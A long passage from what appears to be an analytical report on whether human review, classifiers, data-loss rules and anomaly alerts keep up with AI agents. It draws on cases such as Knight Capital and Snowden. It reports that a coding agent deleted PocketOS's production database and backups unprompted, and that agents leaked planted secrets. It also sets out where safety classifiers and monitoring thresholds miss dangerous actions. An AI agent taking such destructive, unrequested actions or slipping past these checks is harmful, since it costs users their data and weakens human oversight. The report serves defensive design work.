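At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each (an invented but modest allowance for opening a patient's file), they would take 25,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. The software made denials faster to produce, but a real review still took as long as before. The executive behind the system told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

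Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would, which assumes that most won't make the effort. One patient, himself a physician, lost his first appeal over a $350 blood test, and Cigna paid only after an outside doctor reviewed the case. If an agent wrote the appeals, far more than 5% of patients could appeal, and Cigna would then have a queue of appeals to review.

The mortgage cases show that time alone does not ensure that people check what they sign. After the US housing crisis, lenders in many states had to file affidavits (sworn statements) before they could repossess homes through the courts. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), found that employees at all five companies reviewed had signed affidavits without checking the facts, a practice known as robo-signing. A team leader at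 one of the companies, Ally, testified to signing 400 a day and up to 10,000 a month.

Signing 400 affidavits in an eight-hour day allows 72 seconds for each, more than twice what the reviewer in the queue example needs. But the team leader signed without the supporting documents, so the extra time couldn't have revealed a mistake. At Wells Fargo, most signers checked only that their own name was correct. In the inspector general's separate review of Wells Fargo, all 21 sampled loans had affidavits whose signers hadn't verified the facts.

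Refusing was also difficult. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that managers swamped with overdue mortgages heavily pressured staff to work faster. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about how the company notarised documents, and that managers told them to carry on. One of those managers said she didn't recall it.

A notary is supposed to provide a second check by watching the person sign, but at three of the companies, notaries routinely stamped documents without watching. Adding another approver doesn't help much if the same employer puts the same pressure on both. The $25 billion settlement that followed required signers to review reliable evidence of each default and required the companies to train and supervise them. These terms gave signers the information they had lacked, but left it to the companies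 to give them enough time to review it.

### Code review when output doubled

Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many changes per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached the target in ten months. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

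The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved silently stayed at around half. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many others without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to sign off on the rest without it.

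Quality didn't suffer as measured by reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, usually because something broke. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If careful human review had been catching many serious faults, its decline should have produced more reverts. The result counts against the simple view that overloading reviewers leads directly to a collapse in quality.

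The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the lost comments may have concerned style. He and his colleagues also warn that reverts miss some defects and maintenance problems, and that the share of changes reverted can fall simply because the total grows. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of changes rose faster. The share is an even weaker measure of security, because a fault that crashes the product gets noticed within hours, whereas one that exposes customers' data may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

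Code review has become thinner across many organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes made without AI, the figure was 46%, although people still reviewed about 80% of them, as before. A surge of AI-written work can therefore reduce the attention reviewers give to all work, including work done without AI.

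### Fewer and larger decisions

The difference between prompts and plans in Anthropic's data suggests asking people to approve a whole task instead of every step. If an agent's plan contains 40 steps, one approval replaces 40, so the reviewer can spend ten minutes on it and still save time. But the agent may later do something the plan didn't mention, so the system has to compare the agent's actions with the plan and ask again when they differ.

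Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133.

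Once Yan counted the minutes spent writing the rules, it was also doubtful that they saved time. A rule settles a decision in advance only if its author chooses "allow" or "never", and "allow" rules let the other 15 excessive actions through without a prompt.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action. That would help reviewers decide where to spend their time, since a command that overwrites a draft can look much like one that deletes the only copy of a database.

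### Automatic screening

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common three-stage arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person judges the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether that damage is reversible. If the sorting is too coarse, the system blocks safe actions, and if it is too fine, the rules become hard to maintain.

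Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person who approves actions with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks what was flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan.

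Screening can restore both time and attention. In the earlier example of 600 requests an hour, suppose 6 in every 6,000 are dangerous. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones, both rates that Anthropic has published, would stop about 5 of the 6, along with about 24 safe requests. A person who reviewed only the stopped requests would see about 29 in ten hours instead of 6,000, with about 20 minutes for each, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand.

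The classifier also makes mistakes, and nobody sees the actions it wrongly allows. Published error rates vary widely from test to test.

| What the classifier judged | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
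| The planted commands in the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% | Not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion.

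The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as how much the agent should delete. Among all actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far. One reason is that it lets an agent edit files inside its own project without a classifier check, and such edits made up 36.8% of the actions. The fix is to have the classifier also check edits that could affect a running system, which would slow the agent somewhat.

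Ji and colleagues say that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since they ran the test, in or before April 2026. But at the error rates they measured, the reviewer in the example would receive about 190 wrongly blocked requests an hour, more than anyone could judge at 30 seconds each. The classifier would block only about 2 of the 6 dangerous actions. Whether screening relieves the reviewer therefore depends on how clearly users state what they want.

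Hossain and colleagues tried a different kind of screen, which tracks where the data in each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of an agent's test runs that ended in forbidden effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Such tracking could catch the invoice file, which looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

Screening still leaves people with some of the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI for reviews had solved developers' problem with volume. About a quarter of those who used it did so to decide which changes deserved their attention, which is probably a better use than generating more comments for somebody to read.

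### Planted tests and caps

An organisation can check its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a request that they should refuse and that has no effect if approved. A lender that had added one false affidavit a week to the documents awaiting signature would soon have discovered that its signers weren't reading what they signed.

Planted requests also make refusals more common. A reviewer who handles 960 requests a day, one in a thousand of them dangerous, sees about one real danger a day. Five planted requests raise that to about six requests to refuse, which gives the reviewer more reason to keep looking. But the tests take time and cover only the dangers their author thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of the share of dangers a reviewer catches. Someone who catches 17 of 20 could have a true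 rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

A cap on requests per reviewer protects the time available for each decision. If the cap is 60 an hour, a reviewer has a minute for each request, and agents that send 600 an hour need ten reviewers or have to slow down. Curl's limit of two open changes per contributor works similarly. Requests above the cap should wait or expire, and never be approved by default. Managers will then notice a shortage of reviewers because work is delayed, whereas hurried approvals would have hidden it. They will also have a reason to raise the cap whenever a deadline approaches, so whoever answers for the agents' output shouldn't be able to change it alone.

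He et al. recommend planning review capacity alongside the capacity to produce changes, with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Otherwise reviewers will make that decision themselves by quietly approving changes they haven't reviewed.

By the audit's standard, a prompt before every step *fails* once an agent sends more requests than a person can read, because changing the prompt's wording or colours won't give that person more time. Requiring approval for only a few serious decisions *holds with a changed setting*, as long as something else screens the rest and a cap protects the reviewer's time. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

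## Data-loss rules and unusual-behaviour alerts

A person who approves requests one at a time can let sensitive data out without noticing, as with the raw invoice rows in an ordinary-looking file. Organisations therefore also run automatic checks on the data and on the accounts that handle it. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules in software detect or block sensitive data leaving an organisation. A behaviour alert notifies a security analyst when an account does something unusual, such as downloading far more files than it did last month.

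Data-loss rules and unusual-behaviour alerts run in software, so an agent cannot outpace them as it can a human reviewer. Their weak point is their settings, because people decided what counts as sensitive text, and how many files count as a lot, by looking at what other people do.

### How a DLP rule decides

A data-loss prevention (DLP) rule usually checks some combination of the content of a message or file, any label attached to it, the channel it is leaving by, and how much sensitive data it contains. A typical rule might block any email to an outside address if it contains more than ten payment card numbers.

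The simplest content test searches for a pattern, such as 16 digits arranged like a card number. Commercial products, including Microsoft Purview and Symantec DLP, add classifiers trained on examples, according to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026). Pattern matching works well for data with a fixed format but ignores context. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) gives the example of a string that looks like a secret access key, where only the surrounding text shows whether it is a working key or a placeholder from a manual.

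A label test ignores the text and looks for a mark, such as "Confidential", that a person or program has put on the file. It can protect a document that contains no recognisable pattern, but only if it has been labelled.

A channel test covers the routes an administrator has listed, such as email, USB drives and personal cloud storage. Agents often use other routes, including APIs and connections to outside tools. Coverage can be uneven even within one company's products. Microsoft's Insider Risk Management, which scores accounts for risky behaviour, can raise an account's score after a serious DLP alert about email or stored documents. The same feature does not use DLP alerts about Teams chats, employees' devices or the Copilot assistant, which Microsoft says is by design.

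The volume test depends most on human pace. A limit of ten records per email works if nobody sends thousands of emails. Suppose an agent answers 5,000 customers a day and includes one customer's record in each reply (invented figures). No email comes near the limit, but 5,000 records go out each day. The company may want this, but the rule also wouldn't raise an alert if the replies went to the wrong people. Also counting records per account per day would fix this, so the volume test *holds with a changed setting*.

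### When an agent rewords the data

Pattern rules match the form of data, which an agent's ordinary work often changes. If someone asks for a summary of a confidential contract, the summary may give the price and closing date without using any of the original phrases, and if the agent saves it as a new file, that file may have no label. Employees have always been able to paraphrase documents, but paraphrasing 500 of them would take weeks of effort, so security teams could assume that most leaks would be copies.

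There appears to be no public measurement of how well a commercial DLP product catches data in agents' output. The closest evidence concerns data that agents copied unchanged. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake passwords and access keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents routine office tasks. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them to leak anything. In tasks that needed only a summary, a report or a script, five models passed on the planted secrets in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

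Access keys have recognisable formats, so an ordinary pattern rule could have caught many of those leaks if it covered the place where the agent put the data. But Li and colleagues detected leaks mainly by searching for exact copies of the planted text, so their figures provide little evidence about leaks in which the text was reworded. The leak rate also depended heavily on the route. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from 0% to 74.4% across kinds of task. Instructions to leave secrets out reduced the rate to 0.3% in the best case, but general reminders helped only a little. Newer models may behave differently.

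A language model can judge meaning as well as form. Park and colleagues built a filter that uses one to check prompts against a plain-English policy before they reach a coding agent. In a test of 927 prompts, it stopped or held for review 96.5% of the sensitive ones and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones. With a small version of Meta's Llama, the same policy caught only 64.1% of the sensitive prompts. The test did not cover what agents write.

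If agents send 10,000 harmless messages a day, a filter with a 3% error rate wrongly stops 300 of them. A filter also cannot detect a secret that reads like any other sentence. "The offer is 40 million" is harmless in a press release but very sensitive a week earlier. Tracking where the data came from, as Hossain and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

A content pattern works against exact copies of fixed-format data on every channel it covers, but it misses reworded data, and adding more patterns won't fix that.

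### The Copilot label fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Administrators can write data-loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep some material away from it. A Microsoft notice (2026) lists rules that exclude files and emails with certain labels, block prompts containing sensitive information and leave out emails from outside the company.

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential, although label-based DLP rules should have excluded them. The fault affected messages in the Sent and Drafts folders. Microsoft identified it on 21 January 2026, blamed an error in the code and began rolling out a fix in early February. A spokesperson said that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see".

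This was an ordinary software fault in how Copilot enforced labels. One employee asking one question could have triggered it, so it didn't depend on pace or persistence. It is relevant to the audit's fourth step, which lists every route to the same data, because the labels were still in place and other routes may have enforced them, but a new route did not. An organisation can test for this by putting a harmless labelled email in each folder, asking the assistant about it, and repeating the test after updates.

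### How a behaviour alert decides

DLP rules examine the data, whereas behaviour alerts examine the account. The software first builds a baseline, a description of what is normal. The method in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) uses the last 14 days by default and records five things about each user or device:

- how many applications it signed in to
- how many network addresses it used
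- how many devices used its credentials
- what share of its sign-in attempts succeeded
- how many types of request it made

It also keeps baselines for groups, because people in marketing and finance use different systems.

A simple way to compare a day's activity with the baseline is to calculate

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is today's count, *μ* is the account's usual daily average and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies. If someone usually opens 80 files a day with a standard deviation of 20, and the software raises an alert when *z* exceeds 3, the alert comes after 140 files. Commercial products use more elaborate calculations, but they also need some idea of what is normal.

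Microsoft publishes many of its settings. The ones below come from its *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*, a 2024 copy of its *Create threat protection policies in Defender for Cloud Apps*, and its pages on sign-in risks and insider risk. Defender for Cloud Apps monitors how accounts use online services.

| Check | Documented setting | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mass download | More than 10 downloads in 5 minutes | People open files slowly |
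| Comparison with the account's past | 7 days of learning, then comparison with the past month, including active hours | People keep fairly regular hours |
| Impossible travel | Activity in two distant countries within less time than the journey would take | One person uses the account and is in one place |
| Atypical travel | Learning ends after 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes first | People sign in a few times a day |
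| Data sent out over 30 days | Comparison with the organisation or with a peer group | The user has a job title and comparable colleagues |
| Data theft by departing staff | Scoring starts once the personnel system reports a leaving date | The user can resign or lose a job |

An agent that reads 5,000 files in eight hours averages about 52 every five minutes, so it would exceed the mass-download setting all day. An agent that signs in every five minutes would complete the ten-sign-in learning period in under an hour, before the software had recorded even one night of its work. No personnel record will show that an agent is about to leave.

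If an employee's agent runs overnight, activity at 3 a.m. soon becomes normal for that account. A thief who uses the account at that hour then looks less unusual than before, even though nobody has changed a setting.

The 30-day total works better for catching agents than the daily checks do. A program that stays just below a daily limit of 500 files can take almost 15,000 in a month. The 30-day total can reveal this if the account's peers normally take much less.

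An auditor should check the organisation's own settings to see which alerts are switched on, because published defaults do not show this. Microsoft's *Configuration Change* (2023) announced that several policies, including impossible travel and mass download, would by default stop raising alerts and only record the behaviour. The current documentation describes impossible travel as automatically enabled.

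### One account in two places

Impossible-travel alerts are based on the assumption that a person is physically present wherever their account is active. If an account is active in Madrid at 9:00 and in Virginia at 9:10, nobody could have made the journey, so somebody else is probably using the password. But the alert is false if an employee in Madrid has an agent that is legitimately using the account from a Virginia data centre.

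Microsoft's software is designed to avoid such false alarms. It ignores activity from company VPNs, which route traffic through another location, and from cloud providers whose addresses don't show where the user is. It compares locations only by country and doesn't raise an alert when the two countries are neighbours. It also skips non-interactive sign-ins, in which a program presents a token without the user doing anything.

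These exceptions make sense for a check on people, but they exclude much of what agents do. The check doesn't cover an agent with a token. An agent that signs in through a cloud browser may trigger the alert at first, but at the low and medium sensitivity settings the software learns to ignore a user's common locations. A thief who rents a server in the same place could then avoid the alert too.

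The alert is still useful for accounts that only people use. It fails for an account that an agent shares, because activity from two places is now normal. A better check for the agent is a short list of the network addresses it should be working from, which its owner can provide because they decide where it runs.

### Automated copying at the NSA

The risk from automation inside a trusted account predates AI agents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists classified documents about surveillance. The following February, the New York Times quoted a senior intelligence official who said that Snowden had used software to copy files while he did his day job. "We do not believe this was an individual sitting at a machine," the official said, calling the process "quite automated" (reprinted in The Durango Herald). Investigators had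 concluded that monitoring should have easily detected the copying (also reported in Time, 2014).

These were claims by unnamed officials about a man the government wanted to prosecute. Snowden replied through his lawyer, accusing the officials of giving journalists classified information to discredit him. His statement did not specifically address the theory of how he got the files (Common Dreams, 2014).

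The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) later put the number of documents at more than 1.5 million and dated the start of the mass copying to July 2012. Snowden left Hawaii the following May. Spread evenly over roughly 220 working days, that is about 6,800 documents a day, or one every four seconds for eight hours. He surely copied less evenly than that, but the average rate makes the officials' claim that the copying was automated easy to believe.

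The Committee also reported that Snowden's copying did not trigger the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic because his job as a systems administrator included moving large numbers of files between servers. The Committee did not interview Snowden and took much of its account from the NSA, but its explanation fits how alerts based on an account's past activity work. They are of little use for detecting bulk copying when the account already makes bulk transfers.

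Comparing Snowden with his colleagues worked better. Another administrator noticed that his personal network drive held far more than most people's and asked him about it. Snowden gave an answer that fitted his job, and the matter apparently ended there. Silicon UK's *Snowden Used Basic Web Scraping Tools In NSA Breach* reports that people questioned him several times and that he said he was doing network maintenance.

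The officials' view that detection should have been easy is therefore only partly convincing. The volume was enormous for an ordinary employee, but less so for someone whose job was moving files. Many agents will have accounts that routinely move files in large numbers, because organisations deploy them to do work in bulk. To judge such an account, a monitor needs information about which files the task requires, as well as how many the account usually moves.

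### Two hundred agents and one threshold

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and raises an alert whenever an account reads more than 500 files in a day (the figures are invented). On a typical day, ten employees exceed the limit. The company then deploys 200 agents that each read 5,000 files a day for legitimate reasons, and the number of alerts rises to 210 a day.

If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, the daily work grows from two and a half hours to more than 52. If a real thief caused one of the ten original alerts, that alert is now one among 210. The analysts will probably ask someone to raise the limit.

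| Limit | Alerts a day | Files an employee can take daily without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 500, before the agents arrive | 10 | 500 |
| 500 for every account | 210 | 500 |
| 5,000 for every account | 0, unless an employee reads even more | 5,000 |
| 500 for employees and 6,000 for agents | 10 | 500 |

A limit of 5,000 files a day stops agents from triggering alerts, but it also lets a human thief take ten times as many files undetected. Someone who wants 100,000 files would need 20 days instead of 200. Separate limits for agents and people avoid this tradeoff. By the audit's standard, the file limit *holds with a changed setting*.

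Agents should have a tighter limit than a daily total. A thief who takes over an agent's account could read up to 6,000 files a day, and if those replaced the agent's normal reading, the total would look normal. An agent with one job usually needs the same few folders every day, so the company can also alert on any file outside them. An employee's work varies too much for such a strict rule.

Separate limits are possible only if agents have their own accounts. The employee who opens 80 files a day triggers an alert after 140. If an agent uses the same account and reads 5,000 files a day with a standard deviation of 500, the combined average is 5,080 and the alert comes only after about 6,580. On an average day, the employee could then take 1,500 extra files without an alert, instead of 60.

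Too many matches can also switch an alert off. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, Defender for Cloud Apps disables any activity policy that produces more than 50,000 matches a day on three of the last seven days. If a policy matched every file read, eleven of the company's agents would be enough to reach that number.

### The limit on analysts' attention

Research on attack detection supports the concern about volume, though not with data from AI agents. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company with 200 people, 23 software services and 415,040 logged events a day. The experiments measured how many attacks each detection method found before producing ten false alarms in a day, a rough stand-in for what analysts can handle.

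In a simulated company, simple rules that matched known bad events detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms, they detected 1%. A method that combined weak signals about the same account detected 49% with a limit of ten. When the company grew tenfold and the limit stayed the same, the share of attacks detected fell by half. Adding agents could have a similar effect if they generate as many suspicious-looking events as people and services do.

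The system at first missed bulk reading of data, among other attacks. Canale had to add a baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour, and the system then caught 29 of 39 bulk-reading cases. This supports using narrow baselines rather than one general limit. However, the simulation gave the detectors complete logs and reliable identities. On a real set of sign-in logs, the same methods found the intruders within budget only once, so real organisations will probably get worse results.

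A language model can sort the alerts first, but in the simulation, one that removed 90% of the false alarms it saw also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Fixed rules that sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts prevented most of that loss. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) suggests more hopefully that agents could make monitoring of insiders practical across whole organisations, because they can take a user's role and current task into account. It also reports that existing systems still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

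### Bulk export with an application's token

An attacker doesn't need a person's account if an application already has access to the data. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a sales-chat application owned by Salesloft, to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce customer databases. Google's threat intelligence team dated the thefts to about 8 to 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the application's tokens on 20 August.

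The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce themselves, so the tokens were valid and the attackers faced no sign-in prompt. An AI agent connected to a company's data typically uses the same kind of token, though the attack did not require AI.

Alerts designed around people can miss this kind of export. Microsoft's *Common Defender for Cloud Apps threat protection policies* has a recipe for detecting mass downloads that excludes activity from addresses tagged as Microsoft's Azure cloud, to filter out non-interactive activity. This keeps analysts from getting too many alerts about routine programs, but it would also exclude an agent running on Azure. The same page suggests a separate rule for service accounts, which are used by programs, connecting from outside the company's network. That rule identifies these accounts by the start of their names, so it misses any that are named differently.

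Microsoft also has an alert for applications that download files from its storage services in a way that is unusual for the user. It is the closest match to the Drift case among these settings, although it covers Microsoft's storage and not Salesforce. In 2023, Microsoft included it on a list of alerts it was switching off by default.

An application with a narrow job is fairly easy to monitor. If a chat tool normally reads a few hundred customer records a day, an export of the whole database should stand out, provided the baseline measures the application's activity and not that of the employee who connected it. A cap on how many records each token can read would limit the loss even if nobody answered the alert in time.

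### Rules written for agents

Microsoft has begun to treat AI agents separately from human users. Its *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) describes agents as similar to human insiders but with "machine-speed data processing capabilities". Microsoft introduced a policy with its own thresholds, which applies automatically to agents built on its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms. In a later notice (2026), the company scheduled the general release for mid-June to the end of July 2026.

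This is the fix the 200-agent example needs, though Microsoft does not seem to have published how many real incidents the policy catches or how many false alarms it raises. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* describes a related template that mostly checks content, such as sensitive information in an agent's prompts and responses. That template might miss an agent that reads far more files than its task needs.

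The automatic policy also depends on knowing where the agents are. An employee can run one on a laptop under their own account without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested whether software could find such agents by their behaviour. It paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. A detector that also checked whether the program was contacting a language-model service flagged only the agent.

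Such a detector can help an organisation find agents that need their own accounts and baselines, but it doesn't show whether they are doing anything wrong. An agent normally does what its user asked, with the user's permissions. *Detecting Shadow AI* therefore argues that the useful question is whether the organisation has authorised the tool, which no record of its behaviour can show.

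## Delays, undo periods and the time needed to respond

An alert about an unusual download helps only if somebody can act on it in time. An analyst who learns at 9:15 that files left the company at 9:02 can investigate but can't bring them back. People used to have hours to respond to many kinds of damage because causing it took hours. Designers can also provide time deliberately, by delaying an action or letting users undo it for a while afterwards.

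### The response-time condition

A response prevents permanent harm only if

*notice* + *decide* + *act* < *harm*

Here *notice* is the time until a person or program detects that something is wrong, *decide* is the time it takes to choose a remedy, and *act* is the time the remedy takes to work. *Harm* is the time from the first harmful step until nobody can reverse the result.

Suppose the damage takes *n* steps, a person needs *a* seconds for each, and the system waits *d* seconds before making the result permanent. For a program that works *k* times as fast as a person,

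*harm* = (*n* × *a*) / *k* + *d*

Automation shortens the time an attacker needs to act, but it doesn't change the delay built into the system. When the speedup is large, people who respond no faster than before have little more than that delay in which to respond. Often there is no delay, because nobody thought one was necessary.

In an invented example, an employee deletes 600 customer files by mistake, one every 30 seconds, which takes five hours. A colleague notices after an hour, spends ten minutes deciding what to do and needs five more to block the account. By then 150 files are gone, but 450 are safe. An agent that deletes ten files a second finishes in one minute. The colleague still needs 75 minutes, and responding twice as fast wouldn't save any files. If the system kept deleted files for two hours before erasing them, the same 75-minute response would save all 600.

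### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a US start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had removed the database and "all volume-level backups" with one API call, and that "It took 9 seconds."

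*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted a database. Nobody had told the agent to do so. It had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and had used a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the database immediately, with no way to undo it. If someone had deleted the same data through the dashboard, Railway's website for customers, the system would have waited 48 hours before erasing anything.

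Customers' deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out their requests immediately. That was a reasonable design when a programmer had written and tested each script, because someone had already thought about any deletion it requested. An agent may request a deletion that nobody has considered.

The agent's lack of hesitation explains the deletion better than its speed does. The deletion took nine seconds, but it would have been just as quick if a person had sent the same instruction. Railway's *Changelog #0288* says that "A human hesitates before a bad command", whereas an agent goes on to the next tool. The API's safety had depended on that hesitation. Still, the deletion was too fast for a colleague to step in once the agent had sent the instruction.

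#### Where the accounts differ

Crane reported that the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable in the customer's interface, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. If so, Crane had good reason to believe the data was lost.

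Railway recovered it, and Crane announced this on 27 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", which conflicts with the recovery. There was still an outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts at 30 hours.

They also place the blame differently. Crane wrote that "systemic failures" at two vendors had made the deletion inevitable. Abdelwahab stresses that the agent "skipped past" Railway's safeguards by using a "legacy endpoint", an old route into the system, but explains in the same post that the API had always worked this way and that customers' scripts depended on it. Railway had built a safeguard but left it off a route customers still used, so Crane's complaint about Railway seems largely fair.

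When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", but its own explanation is weaker evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such a statement from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so it may not describe what led to the deletion.

#### The repair

Railway's API now uses a soft delete, which hides the data, marks it for removal and erases it only after 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups. In the response-time condition, *d* rose from zero to 172,800 seconds, about 19,000 times as long as the deletion had taken.

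With a soft delete, PocketOS's staff could have restored the data themselves as soon as they noticed the deletion, without waiting for Railway to find a copy. PocketOS would still have gone offline, because its software would have lost access to the database.

The token was a separate cause because it gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the narrower options obvious. A token limited to the agent's task might have prevented the deletion. If the task had required access to that database, limiting the token would not have helped, but the undo period would still have been useful.

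By the audit's standard, Railway's original delay *holds with a changed setting*, since the company only had to extend it to the API.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Delays are less useful when a program makes millions of small mistakes and each one affects somebody else. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the market. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

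Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight was installing a new version on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. Obsolete code on that server started running again. It no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders.

The program made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others in error. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

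At the opening of the market, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's internal accounts. But that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. The monitoring screen showed positions without the limits that applied to them, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for responding to such an incident or deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

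The staff therefore tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there and made the problem worse. They didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect the program. A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would have cut most of the *decide* time from their response.

Knight's staff could also have noticed the problem earlier. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. The emails weren't meant as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. If someone had acted on the first one, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before losing any money.

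#### Limits before the order goes out

The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. No employee watching a screen could have enforced the limit, but software that checked it before sending each order could have.

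US rules already required such checks. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, after automated trading had become an important part of the market. It regarded brokers, which give customers and their own programs direct access to exchanges, as gatekeepers. A broker that reviews trades only afterwards can learn what went wrong, but by then it owns the shares. The SEC observed that the speed of automated systems can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

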